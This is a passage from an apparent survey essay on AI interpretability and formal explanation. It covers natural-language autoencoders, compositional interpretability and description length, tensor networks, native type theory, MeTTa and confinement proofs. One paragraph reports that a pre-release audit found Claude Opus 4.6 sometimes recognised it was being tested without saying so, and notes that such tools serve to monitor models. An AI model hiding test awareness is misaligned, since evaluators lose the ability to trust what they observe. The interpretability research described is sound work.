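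A threefold saving on a problem with 14,400 inputs is modest, and language models are billions of times larger. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed giving up strict proof and assuming that leftover errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the example, this would give the realistic figure of 0.8 instead of 6.4, but as an estimate that could be wrong rather than a guarantee.

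### Reading states as text

The largest laboratories have become less interested in complete decompositions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that it now gives priority to safety work that could bring benefits within about 18 months.

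A complete account of how a trained network works has proved difficult, and some safety work is too urgent to wait for one. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Researchers also need to find out why models have misbehaved in actual incidents.

Lindsey reports better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an internal state in writing, and the other learns to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The description replaces the list f in a sparse autoencoder,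 so researchers don't have to work out what each numbered feature means. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the older tools had taught researchers a great deal, but their output was still too complex to understand without interpretation.

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this finding. But the training requires only that the second copy can use a description, not that the description is true, so a fluent description may be wrong. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

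A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In the question about Dallas, "Texas" would be such a step.

These tools address only part of claim A. A good translation gives the meaning of a state, which the equations for ReLU networks do not. But even perfect descriptions of the states before and after a layer would not include the rule for getting from one to the other, and without such rules we cannot calculate with the descriptions.

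The change of priorities is weak evidence that a full decomposition is impossible, because the teams would have had good reasons to change course even if it were merely slow. Cammarata expects that a whole network may be easier to understand than one part of it, since each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay that welcomes Cammarata's work, also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's founders, on the gloomier possibility that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

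## Explanation as a structure-preserving map

Descriptions of a network's parts explain the whole network only if there is also a rule for combining them. Tull and colleagues, and two years later Gauderis and colleagues, therefore define an explanation as a map from a model to terms that people understand, and they require the map to preserve how the model's parts are combined.

### Diagrams, functions and labels

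A compositional model, as Tull and colleagues define it, consists of:

- a signature, which lists the available wires and boxes and any equations between diagrams built from them
- a semantics, which is a world of actual processes, such as functions, tables of probabilities or quantum operations
- a functor that assigns a set of values to each wire and a process to each box

One of their examples extends the familiar diagram of rain and a sprinkler. A wire carries the season, which two boxes turn into a sprinkler setting and an average rainfall. A third box turns these into the wetness of the floor, and a fourth turns wetness into slipperiness. The functor might give the season wire four values, the sprinkler wire the values 0 and 1, and the other wires any real number.

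An interpretation is a further map, from the model to terms people can understand. Its abstract part names wires and boxes, such as calling one wire "rain". Its concrete part gives meanings to the values on those wires, such as reading 1 on the sprinkler wire as "on". The meaning of a value depends on its wire, so 0.5 could be a brightness on one wire and a size on another.

The labels are not part of the model, and the definition does not specify what makes a term human-friendly. For example, the complete calculi for ReLU networks provide a signature, equations and a functor, but no interpretation.

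### Which models are interpretable

Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and box in its diagram has an interpretation. Linear models and lists of rules normally qualify, because people use them with inputs they understand. One of the examples, a short list of rules that Cynthia Rudin discussed in 2019, predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin argued that it performs as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system for the same task. Each box in the list's diagram tests a condition, such as whether the person is between 21 and 23, so an explanation would mention the same parts as the diagram.

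Standard networks and transformers do not qualify, because usually only their inputs and outputs come with meanings. Tull and colleagues doubt that researchers can label all the internal parts of a network after training, partly because some training methods favor spreading information over many neurons. The circuit for the capital of Texas shows that researchers can label part of even a large model, but a complete interpretation would have to cover the rest of the model too.

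Even a complete interpretation describes the model, not the world. Tull and colleagues point out that a model could predict stroke risk perfectly from facts such as exercise and weight without showing how to lower that risk.

### Explaining an answer by rewriting

Some explanations depend only on how the diagram is connected. If no path leads from an input to an output, that input cannot affect that output. This does not help with an ordinary dense network, where every input has a path to every output.

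A rewrite explanation also uses equations. It starts with the diagram of the model applied to its input and replaces pieces with equal pieces until only the output is left. Every piece along the way must have an interpretation, because otherwise a trace of every multiplication in a network would count as an explanation.

Tull and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads a three-sentence story and answers a question about it. Bob is in the kitchen, Claire is out in the garden, and Alice is following Bob. The model has to answer where Alice is. Each character has a wire, and each sentence is a box on the wires of the characters it mentions. Suppose the model satisfies two equations:

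- Asking where X is, after "X follows Y", gives the same answer as asking where Y is.
- Asking where X is, after "X is in L", gives the answer L.

In words instead of diagrams, the explanation is:

1. Alice follows Bob, so the question "Where is Alice?" becomes "Where is Bob?"
2. The box about Claire is not on Bob's wire, so one can delete it.
3. Bob is in the kitchen, so the answer is "the kitchen".

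This explains more than one answer, because the same steps work for any names and places. It also comes close to the equations between meaningful parts that, according to claim A, networks lack.

For an ordinary language model, similar facts may not combine. Suppose a model describes employed homeowners as reliable, and recommends a loan when told that an applicant is reliable. It still may not recommend a loan when told that an applicant is an employed homeowner, because that is a separate run that does not contain the two earlier runs. A model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running state is easier to reason about. If its state after "employed homeowner" is nearly the same as its state after "reliable", we can substitute one for the other and infer that the model will recommend the loan.

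If two states are only nearly equal, however, the difference between them can grow as they pass through later boxes. If they differ by 0.02 and the next box can at most triple a difference, the outputs differ by at most 0.06. After ten such boxes, the bound is 0.02 × 3¹⁰, or about 1,181, which is too large to be useful. Approximate rewriting therefore needs short chains or boxes that do not magnify errors.

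The equations could come from the design of the model, from training that rewards it for satisfying them, or from experiments on a finished model. Tull and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown in practice that rich enough models with such equations can be trained, and they give only toy examples themselves.

### Making structure and behaviour agree

Gauderis and colleagues build on these definitions. For a box f, let ⟦f⟧ be the function it computes. Let I_S(f) be the explanation based on the box's place in the diagram, and I_C(⟦f⟧) the explanation based on the function. Their central condition is

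I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

and the same must hold for whole diagrams. Tull and colleagues have a similar condition for their abstract and concrete labels.

Explanations based only on behaviour would be identical for the two loan networks that make identical decisions, although the networks work differently. Explanations based only on structure can also mislead. Suppose a bank's engineers draw a system with one box called "affordability check" and another called "fraud check", but training gives both boxes the same function of the same inputs. The names suggest two separate checks, but both boxes perform the same one. In a short summary of the framework, the same group says the condition rules out "just-so stories" that fit behaviour alone.

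As written, the condition is a little too strict. The two ReLU boxes in the thermometer network compute the same function, so the condition would require them to have the same explanation, even though one gives how far the first thermometer reads above the second and the other gives how far it reads below. Tull and colleagues avoid this by letting a function's meaning depend on the wires attached to it.

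In another way, the condition is too weak, because describing every box as "a mathematical function" satisfies it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call compositional faithfulness. One must be able to reconstruct the function each box computes from the box's explanation, to within a chosen error. If every reconstruction is exact, combining them also recovers the function of the whole model. If the reconstructions have small errors, that conclusion needs the same caution as approximate rewriting.

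### The length of an explanation

Many explanations can pass these tests, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They use the principle of minimum description length, which judges a theory by the number of bits needed to write down the theory plus the corrections that make it fit the data. Here the data are the function that the model computes:

length of the function = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

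They call the first term on the right complexity. The second measures faithfulness, since a more faithful explanation needs fewer corrections.

The slightly faulty network for the distance between x and y computes ReLU(x − y) + 0.9 · ReLU(y − x). The explanation "it computes the distance" is short, but needs the correction "except that the answer is 10% too small when y is larger". Including this exception in the explanation makes it longer but leaves nothing to correct.

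Statisticians usually minimise the sum of the two terms, because their data contain noise. A trained network's function is known exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues fix how much error is acceptable and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. If x and y lie between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.1 are acceptable, "it computes the distance" is an adequate explanation.

The length of an explanation in human terms is hard to calculate, so they replace it with an upper bound made up of three costs:

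- the wiring of the diagram
- the functions inside the boxes
- the rule for interpreting those functions in human terms

Anyone with all three could work out the explanation, so it cannot contain more information than the three combined. The first two terms make up the representation complexity, which a computer can calculate once someone has chosen a code. The third is the interpretation complexity, which depends on the listener.

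### Simplifying a model without changing what it does

A refinement replaces each box in a model with a diagram, while the function of the whole model stays the same or nearly the same. It is compressive if representation complexity does not increase.

Gauderis and colleagues work through a linear classifier that turns 64 numbers into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

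| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box connects all inputs to all scores | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared box feeds both an animal box and a colour box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The shared box no longer feeds the colour box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last change removes one wire, saving 16 bits, and eight weights, saving another 64. It preserves the function only if those weights had no effect on the colour scores. Afterwards, one can explain the colours without mentioning the animals.

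The final version can be shortened further. Because the classifier is linear, the formerly shared box and the animal box can merge into one table of 64 weights, which reduces the total to 1,136 bits, counted as before. Merging boxes is the reverse of refinement, so a good search must be able to join parts as well as split them.

The framework also gives a way to compare existing methods by how closely the new description has to follow the original model:

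| Method | What has to match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | No decomposition to match | Different mechanisms behind the same function |
| Attention heads as parts | The original parts, unchanged | Units that cross heads or sit inside one |
| Transcoders | Each component separately | Patterns that span several components |
| Attribution graphs | The output of the whole model | What each original component does |
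| Networks trained to have few connections | Nothing | The workings of any earlier network |

The table shows why better methods of decomposition have not simply replaced older ones. A method with more freedom can find more natural parts, but those parts are harder to locate in the original network.

### When compression improves an explanation

A shorter description of a model can be harder to interpret, for instance if it replaces simple linear parts with unfamiliar non-linear ones. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, the shorter description is worthwhile if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

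Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes 500 bits to represent and 200 to interpret. A refinement saves 100 bits of representation, but its new parts take 60 more bits to interpret. The total falls from 700 to 660, so the refinement passes. If the new parts took 130 more bits to interpret, the total would rise to 730 and the explanation would be worse, even though the model's description would still be 100 bits shorter.

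The 40 bits saved in the first case lower the upper bound. The shortest possible explanation of the whole model stays the same, because it must agree with the explanation based on the function, and an exact refinement does not change the function. The refinement provides a better way to reach that explanation through the parts. This helps someone who has to understand a large model piece by piece, but the benefit is more modest than "a shorter explanation" suggests.

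The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a way to measure the figure of 60. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* contains definitions and proofs but no experiment on a trained network. In the animal classifier, Gauderis and colleagues assume that interpretation gets no harder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability methods, calls the right measure of simplicity an open question.

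The framework offers a conjecture, called explanatory optimism, rather than a measurement. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the strong version, that people can understand the algorithmic structure of networks that generalise, and argues that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, which covers most of a system's important behaviour. The idea behind the conjecture is that a network succeeds by exploiting regularities in its task, and that people often have concepts for the same regularities.

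Anyone who accepts the conjecture can choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people are expected to find easier, such as sparse ones. Gauderis and colleagues prove that if the code ranks models exactly by how hard people find them to interpret, every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion. This is almost true by definition, since it assumes that a shorter description is never harder to interpret. Choosing such a code also requires already knowing what people find easy. With ordinary compression, a shorter description can be harder to interpret. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the text inside it but much harder to read.

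Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture could be false, and none of their theorems depends on it. They add that if a model's parts have no simpler interpretation, failing to find a successful refinement will show this. But the search could also fail because it missed a good refinement, or because the code was a poor guide to what people find difficult.

They also need the diagrams to stay a manageable size, since splitting boxes adds wires. They cite a result that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a reasonable number of small functions with only a few inputs each. This limits the size of the diagram but does not make its parts meaningful. A circuit of logic gates is such a breakdown, and a diagram of a million gates would explain very little.

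Researchers could test directly whether shorter diagrams are easier to understand. They could give one group a short diagram of a network and another group a longer diagram of the same network, allow both the same study time, and compare how well each group predicts the effect of changing a box.

### Sentences, audiences and purposes

*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti et al., 2023) defines an explanation differently, as either a set of sentences in a formal language or a model of such sentences, which assigns concrete meanings to their symbols. "If it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane" is an explanation of the first kind. A saliency map is an explanation of the second kind, and the corresponding sentence would list the important pixels.

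A saliency map and a bar chart of feature importance look very different, but if they cover the same number of features, each can be translated into the other. A study that finds people prefer one of them has therefore compared two ways of drawing explanations with the same expressive power.

The definition does not require an explanation to be true. A program that answered "if it flies, it is a plane" for every picture would still produce explanations by this definition. Barbiero and colleagues use a functor to map a general template for learning systems to particular systems, but it does not connect the structure of an explanation to the structure of the model. They leave a definition of understandability to future work.

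*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, is in a language the audience understands, and serves the purpose. Showing this requires dividing the model into parts, giving evidence for a hypothesis about what each part does, and explaining how the parts combine. For example, knowing what age and blood pressure each contribute to a risk score is not enough to tell whether the score adds or multiplies those contributions.

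They apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. Their explanation has 12 statements about single predictors, for example that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Four more statements combine the predictors into groups, and a final one combines the groups. The explanation is meant for academics who know predictive models, so this example does not show that a patient could follow it.

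Unlike Tull and colleagues, Merry and colleagues think a model may be too large to explain. They consider a linear model with 10,000 inputs. Each weight is easy to explain, but most people learn nothing useful from being told that "all 10,000 contributions add up", so the model is probably not explainable unless the inputs form meaningful groups. Tull and colleagues would count even a huge model as interpretable if all its parts had meanings, though a person might need software to trace a decision. A compromise is to measure explanations by description length, so that the large model has an explanation but a very long one.

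Merry and colleagues are less convincing on why dense networks fail, because a large search space does not by itself make a search hard. They note that the 336 connections in a small network have about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, which they consider far too many to search for meaningful parts. But a hundred numbered cards have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and anyone can sort them. A dense network is hard to search because it has no obvious place to start. Merry and colleagues present their test only as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. They also do not address how to judge the quality of an explanation or what resources are needed to produce one.

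### Early results from tensor networks

Gauderis and colleagues suggest automating refinement with tensor networks, which are diagrams of tables of numbers joined along shared dimensions. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, also argue for converting neural networks into this form, but they describe the benefits for mechanistic interpretability only as potential.

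*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the first quantitative results. In the paper's networks, each layer multiplies weighted sums of its inputs together and uses no ReLU, so the whole network computes a polynomial. One can simplify a polynomial from its coefficients alone, without running it on any data, just as (x + y)(x − y) simplifies to x² − y².

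These networks scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on photographs of house numbers, with one to four layers. Comparable ReLU networks scored between 85.7% and 88.0%. The paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal, but the gap is about two percentage points for most depths.

Dooms and colleagues compressed a three-layer network, removing about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy and about 90% with only a small loss. Most of what remained in the first two layers was simple addition of patterns, some of which looked like edges or rough digits. Analysing the layers one at a time did not reveal this structure. The layers then seemed to use 83 to 229 dimensions, compared with 2 to 13 when the analysis took the whole network into account. These results are good evidence for restructuring a model as a whole, at least for small models. The evidence that the restructured model is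 easier to understand is that the patterns look sensible. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. It replaces the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds with quadratic expressions, which can pick out curved regions. Two such features add up to another of the same kind, which can be calculated from their coefficients. One feature in Qwen 3.5, an open language model, responds to years. Another is positive for "for example" and negative for most other uses of "for". Building features from several simpler ones reproduced the model's states more accurately. But the method does not settle which features are the right ones, because autoencoders with different assumptions about the shape of features still found different features, although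 in the same subspace of the model's states.

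## Deriving a type system from a calculus

Tull and colleagues start with a finished model and look for terms that people can understand. One can also start with a formal language whose parts already have exact behaviour, and derive from it a logic whose statements describe what its programs do and serve as types. Some are behavioural types, which describe what a program can do as it runs as well as what data it accepts and returns.

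A calculus, in this sense, is a very small programming language. It has the generators and equations of an equational presentation, plus rewrite rules for how a term changes as it runs. A rewrite represents a step of computation and, unlike an equation, goes only one way. Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Meta-MeTTa* that physics, computer science and mathematics all describe computation like this, with a collection of states and "laws of motion". The specification of the Java virtual machine also has this form.

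Stay and Meredith recount in their slides, *LADL*, that the work began when Greg Meredith was exploring chips tiled with many copies of a small engine for running communicating processes. He needed to reason about which processes ran on which chips, but he had no type system for the whole arrangement. Designing one by hand for every such language would be slow, so he and Stay looked for a general recipe.

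### Formulas as sets of terms

*Logic as a distributive law* (Stay and Meredith, 2016) describes an algorithm that turns a calculus into a type system. The algorithm takes as input the calculus's sorts (the kinds of term), the constructors that build terms, and the equations and rewrites. The paper's simplest example has one sort and two constructors: a dot, which joins two terms, and e, which leaves any term it is joined to unchanged.

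The algorithm then adds "true", "false", AND, OR and NOT, as if they were further constructors. One can mix the two vocabularies freely. If a, b, c and d are basic terms, one possible formula is

(a OR (b · d)) · (c OR d)

A formula denotes the set of terms that fit it. The left and right factors each allow two choices, so this formula denotes four terms: a·c, a·d, b·d·c and b·d·d. Moving each OR outwards past the dots turns the formula into this set, much as x(y + z) becomes xy + xz. This is the distributive law of the paper's title. It takes a construction whose parts are sets of terms and gives the set of all terms that can be built by choosing one term from each part.

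Even this tiny language can express something interesting. Let the terms be the whole numbers from 1 up and let the dot be multiplication, so that e is 1. Then

(NOT e) AND NOT ((NOT e) · (NOT e))

denotes the numbers that are not 1 and are not the product of two numbers other than 1, which are the primes. The number 7 fits, but 6 does not, because it is 2 · 3. Nobody had to add a notion of primality to the language.

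The recipe does not work for every calculus and every kind of collection. Stay and Meredith give a counterexample from the SKI calculus, a minimal language with three basic terms (S, K and I) that can express any program. K takes two inputs and returns the first. Suppose we collect terms in ordered lists instead of sets, and give K the inputs S and [S, K, I]. Applying K's rule first discards the list and leaves [S]. Distributing over the list first gives three calculations, each of which returns S, so the result is [S, S, S]. The two results are equal as sets but not as lists. The slides end with the goal of handling any combination of languages and a note that much work remains.

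### "Possibly" and the function type

These formulas describe only how a term is built. To describe behaviour, Stay and Meredith add an operator based on a term with two holes, C. The formula u⟨C⟩v denotes

{t : C[t, u] can rewrite to v}

In words, these are the terms t that, when put in the first hole with a u in the second, give something that can turn into a v. The operator generalises "possibly" from modal logic, the logic of what can or must be true.

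Now let C be "apply the first hole to the second". The formula then denotes the terms that can produce a v when applied to a u, which is roughly the function type u → v. Most type theories take this type as basic, and Stay and Meredith call it surprising that it is only a special case. If C is instead "run the two side by side", the same operator describes processes that can bring about v when run alongside a u.

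But "possibly" is weaker than what programmers usually want from a type. Stay and Meredith note that the difference disappears in the SKI calculus, because the order of rewriting cannot change the final answer. The difference remains for communicating processes, because if two processes are waiting for the same message, either may get it, and what happens next depends on which one does.

There is a similar gap on the input side, because in the slides a term has type u → v if it gives a v for *some* u. By that definition, halving would have the type "even number → even number" because it turns 4 into 2, even though it turns 6 into 3. The later theory of native types requires a v for every u, as in ordinary type theory.

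### Native type theory

Williams and Stay (2021) avoid constructing a distributive law for each case by combining two standard constructions from category theory. In *Native Type Theory (Part 1)*, Williams (2021) describes trying many approaches with Stay and Meredith over two years before they settled on this one, the simplest.

The first of the method's three stages is to write the language as a theory, with sorts, constructors and equations. Rewrites also get their own sort, and each has a source term and a target term. Giving rewrites a sort is the paper's main original contribution, because it lets one make statements about steps of computation in the same way as about terms.

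The second stage is to collect all the terms of each sort, including unfinished terms that contain variables and everything those terms become when their variables are filled in. A family of sets organised this way is a presheaf. The presheaves over a theory form a topos, a category that is enough like the category of sets to have its own logic.

The last stage is to use that logic as a type system. A predicate picks out some of the terms, on the condition that if an unfinished term satisfies it, so does every way of completing the term. In symbols, the whole procedure is

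T → P(T) → L(P(T))

where T is the theory, P(T) is its topos of presheaves and L(P(T)) is the language of that topos. The types are "native" because they come from the language's own constructors plus general logic. For example, Williams (2021), in *Native Type Theory (Part 3)*, defines multi-threaded processes with the formula ¬0 | ¬0, where 0 is the process that does nothing and the bar means "side by side". It describes two parts running at once, neither of which is 0.

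Under this treatment of unfinished terms, the law "q or not q" fails, as it does in plain type theory. For example, a variable x that stands for any process isn't 0 yet, but someone could fill in 0 for it, so neither "x is 0" nor "x is not 0" holds.

To describe behaviour, Williams and Stay start with any predicate φ and define two more, one for terms that can reach φ in one step and one for terms whose every possible step leads to φ. Repeating these gives types such as "can become φ" and "is always φ". One can also follow the steps backwards, for instance to accept only processes that could not have come from an untrusted state.

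A translation from one language to another lets each type in the target language determine a type in the source language. For example, if a compiler translates C++ into a small calculus, a type of well-behaved terms in the calculus determines a type containing the C++ programs whose translations are well behaved.

Williams and Stay contrast native type systems with those that Microsoft, Facebook and Google have added to JavaScript at great expense. None of those is sound, so a program can pass the type checker and still break the rules its types express. A native type system for JavaScript would be sound by construction, but only for JavaScript as the formal theory describes it. Any mistake in the theory would carry over to the types.

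### A process that sends only on permitted channels

Stay and Meredith say their logic can express confinement, which means that a process only ever sends messages on channels in a given set. The firewall formulas in both papers restrict the channels a process receives on, but one can adapt them to restrict sending.

The running example of Williams and Stay is the ρπ-calculus, a language of processes that communicate over named channels. A simplified version has four constructors:

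- 0 does nothing
- out(n, m) sends the message m on channel n
- in(n, x. p) waits for a message on channel n, calls it x, and continues as p
- p | q runs p and q side by side

It has one rewrite rule, where ⇝ stands for a step:

out(n, m) | in(n, x. p) ⇝ p, with m in place of x

Suppose a bank wants a program that receives loan applications on the channel "apply" and returns a copy to the applicant on "reply". It must never send anything on another channel, such as "web". The term is

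p = in(apply, x. out(reply, x))

For one run, put p next to an applicant who sends a form and then waits for the copy:

out(apply, form) | in(apply, x. out(reply, x)) | in(reply, y. 0)
⇝ out(reply, form) | in(reply, y. 0)
⇝ 0

This run is safe, but it covers only one form and one applicant. The confinement type covers all of them. Let Confined be the largest collection of processes in which every process meets two conditions:

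1. No part of it is ready to send on a channel other than "reply".
2. Every step it can take, alone or by exchanging a message with its surroundings, turns it into another process in the collection.

In symbols, with ν for "the largest X such that" and □X for "every step leads to X",

Confined = νX. ¬(out(¬reply, anything) | anything) ∧ □X

To prove that p has this type, it is enough to find any collection that contains p and meets both conditions, since Confined is the largest. The collection consisting of p, out(reply, m) for every message m, and 0 will do:

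- p is only waiting, so it isn't ready to send. Its one possible step is to receive some m, which turns it into out(reply, m).
- out(reply, m) is ready to send, but on a permitted channel. Once something receives the message, 0 is left.
- 0 sends nothing and takes no steps.

These three checks settle the matter for infinitely many messages and for any surroundings.

The words "with its surroundings" are essential. Consider a leaky version of the program:

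q = in(apply, x. (out(reply, x) | out(web, x)))

On its own, q can only wait, so a type that considered only the steps q can take by itself would accept it, even though q publishes the first application it receives. Williams and Stay distinguish rewrites inside a closed system from transitions that involve the environment, and confinement has to be defined in terms of those transitions. Under the definition above, q fails after one step.

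The process in(apply, x. out(x, receipt)) fails for a different reason. It sends its receipt on whatever channel the message names, which could be "web". The risk is greater in the full calculus, because messages are programs that the receiver can run. Williams and Stay handle such cases with refined binding, which changes the communication rule so that a process receives only data satisfying a stated predicate. If the predicate required the input to be a permitted channel name, this process would be confined too.

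### MeTTa, OSLF and what exists so far

The most ambitious plan for these ideas is part of Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduces as a mostly new redesign of OpenCog, a framework for building artificial general intelligence. According to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting* (2021), Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, is meant as its lowest-level "language of thought" and includes basic tools for defining new type systems and specialised languages.

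Meredith and colleagues describe MeTTa as a language in which both people and future AI systems would program the behaviour of AI systems. Their paper specifies the language using states and rewrite rules. The specification is mainly meant to define what counts as a correct implementation, so that independent teams can build compatible versions and prove that a compiler preserves a program's behaviour. It also defines when two programs behave alike, although no algorithm can decide this in every case.

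Because MeTTa has rewrite rules, one could in principle derive native types for it, a construction that developers working on the language call OSLF. *Native Type Theory (OSLF)*, a page of their notes on cljdoc, gives examples such as the type of computations that never change the system's knowledge base, and a type that restricts a query so that a variable can match only numbers.

Two of the definitions on the page do not match their descriptions. The page defines states that "always terminate" as those that can reach a final state. This is too broad, because it includes a program that chooses at random between stopping and looping forever, which may never stop. The type of statements that are safe to add to a knowledge base is too narrow. It requires a statement to be consistent with every consistent knowledge base, which excludes almost every ordinary fact, because a knowledge base that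 contains only the fact's denial is also consistent. These are small slips in informal notes, but they show how easily a type can guarantee something other than what its author intended.

MeTTa has a working implementation in Rust, which Ecosyste.ms' *hyperon-experimental* lists with updates as late as February 2025. The derived type system is much less advanced. cljdoc's *MeTTaIL Rust Prototype* marks parsing, basic type checking and rewriting as complete, the language of predicates as in progress, and the presheaf construction and behavioural types as only planned. cljdoc's *Implementation Roadmap* puts behavioural types third and full OSLF fourth of nine phases, with none of their tests marked as done. These notes are unsigned and undated, so development may have moved on. But Williams and Stay also described implementation as a plan, and argued that most of the necessary tools already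 existed.

Neither Meredith's 2016 paper nor the slides on these logics discuss neural networks or present a type as the reason for an output. They deal with security, concurrency and correct software. Anyone who cites them for the idea that types supply the "why" that neural networks lack would still need to defend that idea separately.

### Certifying the run as well as the program

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a well-typed term is a proof that the program meets its type. An essay from the research lab Ink & Switch points out that this proof certifies the program but not its execution. The rules for running a program are usually outside the language, in a compiler or interpreter that the user has to trust. If the compiler has a bug, the bank's program could leak applications despite a valid proof of confinement.

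The essay introduces alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant developed in the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research agency. In alifib a type is a collection of building blocks, and the rewrite rules are among them. One example has two letters, a and b, and a rule called swap that turns "a b" into "b a". A run on the word "a b a b" might go

a b a b ⇝ b a a b ⇝ b a b a ⇝ b b a a

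The word is a one-dimensional diagram, a row of letters. The run is a two-dimensional diagram, with the first word along one edge, the last along the opposite edge, and the three swaps in between. The run is also a term of the language, so the same checker checks both programs and runs. Likewise, evaluating 57 × (12 + 30) produces a checked record of the whole calculation, with the result, 2394, as its final edge.

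A user still has to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, though the essay describes the checker as small enough to read. The language, alifib, has a working interpreter and browser interface, but its input and output handling is still under development, so it can't yet be used to certify what a deployed system did in the world.

A certified run is an unusually reliable how-explanation, but it does not explain why the word ended up with every b before every a. The reason lies in the number of pairs in which an a comes before a b. The word "a b a b" has three such pairs, and each swap removes exactly one. Every run must therefore stop at "b b a a" after three swaps, in whatever order they happen. This argument covers every run, and the record of a single run does not contain it.

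### Is a type a why?

The confinement example tests the reading of the term as the how and the type as the why. If someone asks why an application never appeared on the web, answering "because the program has the type Confined" is close to saying that it didn't because it never does. The typing derivation is more helpful because it shows that after receiving an application, the program can only send it on "reply". So the type specifies what is guaranteed, and the derivation explains why the guarantee holds.

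A failed derivation can also show a programmer why a program is unsafe and where to fix it. In a discussion below Williams's post, Richard Williamson describes a short C program that fills a 100-entry array with as many ones as the user requests. Stay traces how a check would proceed. Each write is safe only if its position is inside the array, so the number the user types must be at most 100. The check would fail because nothing in the program enforces this limit.

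Neither the type nor the derivation justifies the bank's rule or explains why the bank chose it, as with the thermometers' one-degree limit. The type may still be evidence of what someone wanted, since Stay describes types as a second, independent expression of the programmer's intent, which the compiler compares with the first. But the second expression can also be wrong, as with the type of programs that "always terminate".

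One term also has many types, and they differ greatly in how much they explain. The bank's program p has all of these:

| Type | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Any process | Nothing |
| Sends only on "reply" or "web" | Sending on any other channel |
| Sends only on "reply" | Sending on "web" too |
| Is exactly in(apply, x. out(reply, x)) | Every other program |

The first type explains nothing, since every process has it, and the last just repeats the program. Williamson objects that rich types tend towards the last kind. A full description of a program that processes bytes from a sensor would be the same program in another language, harder to read and just as likely to contain a bug. Stay replies that programmers can choose what a type leaves out, and gives the example of a C++ class that tracks the permitted range of a whole number. Kenton Varda wrote the class and used it throughout the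 data-exchange library Cap'n Proto. The compiler then found several arithmetic errors, including one that nobody had noticed. The ranges worked because they were far simpler than the code, so the example supports Williamson's point about simplicity as much as Stay's point about types.

The other difficulty is checking, because rich behavioural types can be undecidable, whereas an ordinary type checker gives an answer for every program. For any program, one can build a process that runs it and then sends a message on "web" if it ever stops. This process is confined exactly when the program never stops, so deciding confinement would mean solving the halting problem, which is undecidable. Stay readily accepts such limits. Some proofs would be automatic, and the programmer would have to build others with a proof assistant. The types are still useful, as the short proof about p shows, but a derived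 type system provides the language for stating a guarantee and not necessarily the proof.

None of these works reports matching a trained network on a perceptual or language task. Their examples are numbers, combinators, communicating processes and short pieces of code, all of which have exact rules. Deriving a logic from a programming language doesn't supply the missing specification of what counts as a picture of a cat. The MeTTa roadmap includes work with language models, but only in its eighth phase.

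Types can still guarantee properties of a program that contains a network. Suppose the bank replaces out(reply, x) with out(reply, f(x)), where f is a network that scores the application. As long as f only computes a value, the same three checks prove that the program is confined, because they don't depend on the message's content. The applicant could be sure that the score went nowhere else, but would still not know why it was low.

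## Building types and equations into a network

The proof that the bank's program is confined treats the scoring network as a black box, but a specification can also constrain the network itself. Designers can build a law into the architecture so that the network obeys it whatever its weights, reward the network for obeying it during training, or prove after training that the network obeys it. In each case, training still sets the weights, so some of the network's behavior may remain unexplained.

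### Laws that fix the weights

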